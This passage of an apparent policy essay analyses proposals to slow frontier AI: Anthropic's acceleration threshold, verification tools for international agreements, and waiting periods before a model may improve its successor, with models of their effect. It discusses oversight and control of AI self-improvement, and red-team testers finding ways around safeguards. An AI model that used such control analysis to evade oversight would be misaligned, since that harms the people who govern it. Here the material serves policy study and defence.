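Anthropic changed its position within days. In early November it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, it said that model probably didn't meet it. In a November 10 filing, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The last two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about the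 direction of the company's research.

Deciding based on forecasts makes sense when measurements come late. A benchmark can show faster progress only after the research behind it has finished, and Anthropic admitted in its filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterward. Kinniment and colleagues find that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure. But Anthropic's forecasts are among the redacted evidence, so outsiders can't check the decision.

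The policy does not require Anthropic to stop when the threshold is met. Anthropic plans to record more of its AI development, pursue ambitious security research, and assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by studying their internal workings. It also wants its own testers to find more ways around its safeguards than outside participants do, which it had already achieved for its biological-weapons filters a month before the filing. The company says it is still evaluating what meeting the threshold implies.

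In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its earlier unilateral commitments to pause. In November, the organizers of a statement calling the company unsafe cited that decision (The Next Web, 2026, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*). The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

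A good argument for the change is that if one company stops while competitors are weeks behind, they soon take the lead, and the world loses a developer that was willing to stop. But Amodei also argues that responsible practices spread, because rivals copy them once job candidates cite them as the reason they chose Anthropic. If so, a commitment to pause might have spread too. A promise to pause as soon as the other leading companies do would keep some of this influence at much less risk.

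A threshold still has some use without a fixed response. Investors, governments and rivals now know that Anthropic expects its research to accelerate further, which could persuade governments to act or rivals to race harder. Defining the threshold is easy, but a company that acts on it could lose its lead. Developers in other countries may have no such threshold, and a threshold based on research speed won't be triggered by an actor that gains control by buying up competitors. According to GovAI's paper, whose contributors include OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, the chance to act may be gone once an intelligence explosion begins. The first response should therefore be something a company can do immediately, such as keeping its newest model out of research.

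### Technology to verify agreements

If two governments agree to limit AI, each needs a way to tell whether the other is cheating. CFG proposes three tools that Europe could develop and offer to both sides. Hardware tracking shows where chips are. Secure computation lets inspectors check facts about a training run without seeing the model. Tamper-evident logs record what the chips have done. Each log entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it, so if someone changes an old entry, the code in the next one no longer matches. Inspectors would still need to compare the log with the number of chips and their electricity use, because a company could leave activity out of the log.

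In June 2026 Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI development. Scientific American notes that the company gave few specifics but pointed to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Inspectors could count missiles and watch them being destroyed. They can also count chips, but they can't count software advances, which seem to have produced much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

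Verification therefore works best for large training runs and when a few suppliers make nearly all the chips, as in the third test case. It works less well in the first, where a laboratory can speed up with the chips it already has. It fails for small copies of open-weight models running on ordinary servers. The tools are also useless if governments don't want an agreement, and a register of data centers could help an enemy choose targets for sabotage. The tools are still worth developing before any talks begin, because they take years to design.

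Diplomacy is at a much earlier stage. The United States and China have taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would help with accidents but wouldn't verify anything. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British law.

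The G20 is a sensible place to start because both the United States and China belong to it. Human oversight and disclosure are useful in most scenarios. But principles without inspections would mainly bind governments that already intended to follow them. Waiting for the Compact could also leave Britain without its own law in the year when some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research.

### What a waiting period would do

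Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier AI development without stopping it. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress had become much faster since about the summer and that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up. The November essay proposes requiring a company that trains a significantly more capable frontier model to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified government agency could lengthen it substantially.

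Anthropic has started with a smaller step. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, and it may lengthen the wait later. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company also moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its safeguards. It will wait longer if its safety work isn't ready by then.

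Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much time these delays would gain. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a version of the same model to estimate how much later superintelligence would arrive, so the two sets of results are not independent.

| Rule | AI replaces human AI researchers | AI automates nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
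|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |

In Lifland's model, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. None of these measures provides close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

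A wait has a limited effect because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A simple equation shows when it matters more. Suppose AI does all the research, and progress is proportional to the ability C of the model in use, which is w days old:

dC/dt = k · C(t − w)

Without a wait, ability would grow exponentially at rate k. With a wait of length w, it still grows exponentially, but at a lower rate r, where r = k · e^(−rw). The table gives the resulting doubling times.

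| Doubling time with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 189 days | 218 days |
| 60 days | 69 days | 94 days |
| 30 days | 39 days | 60 days |
| 7 days | 14 days | 29 days |

A 60-day wait makes slow progress only about a fifth slower, but it quadruples a doubling time of one week. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor from running out of control. The comparison fits this equation well because the rule would do little in today's conditions and much more in an explosive takeoff. Since people still do part of the research and computing power also limits it, the real effect on progress today is probably even smaller than in the first row.

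The wait also gives evaluators time to test models. METR's ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 would use up Anthropic's entire 14-day wait, leaving no time to act on the results. An eleven-week investigation like the one into research acceleration would fit into 90 days but not into 60. A longer wait might therefore be worthwhile for testing, even if it hardly slowed progress.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) objects that 14 days is far too short. Häggström optimistically supposes that the decisive stage of self-improvement takes six more generations of Claude, so the waits would add up to 84 days even if nobody did any useful research during them. Such a delay barely changes the danger for someone who thinks alignment needs many more years, though a short experiment is a reasonable first step if the main aim is to test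 the rule before making it law.

Any version also needs a clear definition. AI companies have long used models for minor tasks such as filtering data, and Lorica asks what should count as AI-driven self-improvement. A company could also train ten slightly better models in a row, none "significantly" better than the last. Lifland's estimates assume the wait covers every small improvement, an assumption Lifland calls generous. Pacing also depends on outside access, because embedded evaluators would need records of which model worked on which project.

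### Adding a public release to the wait

Patel likes the waiting period but would add the condition that no model could help build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. Under this rule, Anthropic could not have used Mythos for AI research unless Fable had also been available to the public.

Patel expects that under this rule, millions of users would find failures that a company's own testers missed, governments and the public would see what AI could do, the leading company would find it harder to gain power in secret, and laboratories would have less reason to race. The rule addresses the first two test cases better than Amodei's, because a waiting period alone would still let a company keep its model secret. The rule's start date is also easier to check, since everyone can see when a company releases a model.

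Patel's rule has a drawback when open-weight models follow closed ones. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model in January and wants to use it for research in April, and open-weight developers match any closed model three months after its release. Under a 90-day version of Amodei's rule, the laboratory could keep the model private until July, and the open-weight version would follow in October. Under Patel's rule, the laboratory would have to release the model in January, and the open-weight version would arrive in April. Defenders get three months of public warning under either rule, but a dangerous ability spreads six months earlier under Patel's.

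If public models refused to do frontier AI research, as Patel suggests, rivals couldn't use them directly to build their own successors. But a trailing rival can still train on a model's answers to ordinary programming questions, and better programming helps with AI research. Patel's rule is better if the main threat is a laboratory that pulls ahead in secret, while Amodei's is better if the main threat is misuse of open-weight models, provided the company warns defenders privately before the release.

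### Pacing and competitors

Neither rule slows a laboratory it does not cover. If only one company adopts a 60-day wait while its American competitors are a few weeks behind, it will probably lose the lead. This explains much of the difference between what Amodei recommends and what Anthropic does. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company indicated before its stock market listing that pacing had to be industry-wide, apart from embedded evaluators. The 14-day wait goes a little further than that, but a law covering every American developer would remove most of the competitive disadvantage within the United States.

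By public scores, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed model in early December. A rule that delays superintelligence by 126 days could erase that lead if Chinese laboratories continued at full speed. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because those laboratories have fewer chips and learn partly from American models, which would be improving more slowly. Amodei also supports three bills on chip controls (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) and thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

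That is plausible for a wait of two or three months, but not for the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks alignment requires. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI has great benefits. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely.

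The disagreement is therefore largely about how long alignment will take. If AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, as Amodei believes, a delay that postponed those cures by even four months would lead to many deaths. The delay is still justified if the extra months substantially reduce the chance of a catastrophe, which depends on whether laboratories use them for safety work.

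Lifland also differs from Amodei in wanting to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Amodei prefers to block models that reach certain abilities without matching improvements in safety and security. A cap doesn't require officials to judge how safe a model is, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can check what a model was used for. But it wouldn't stop progress from better ideas or affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded.
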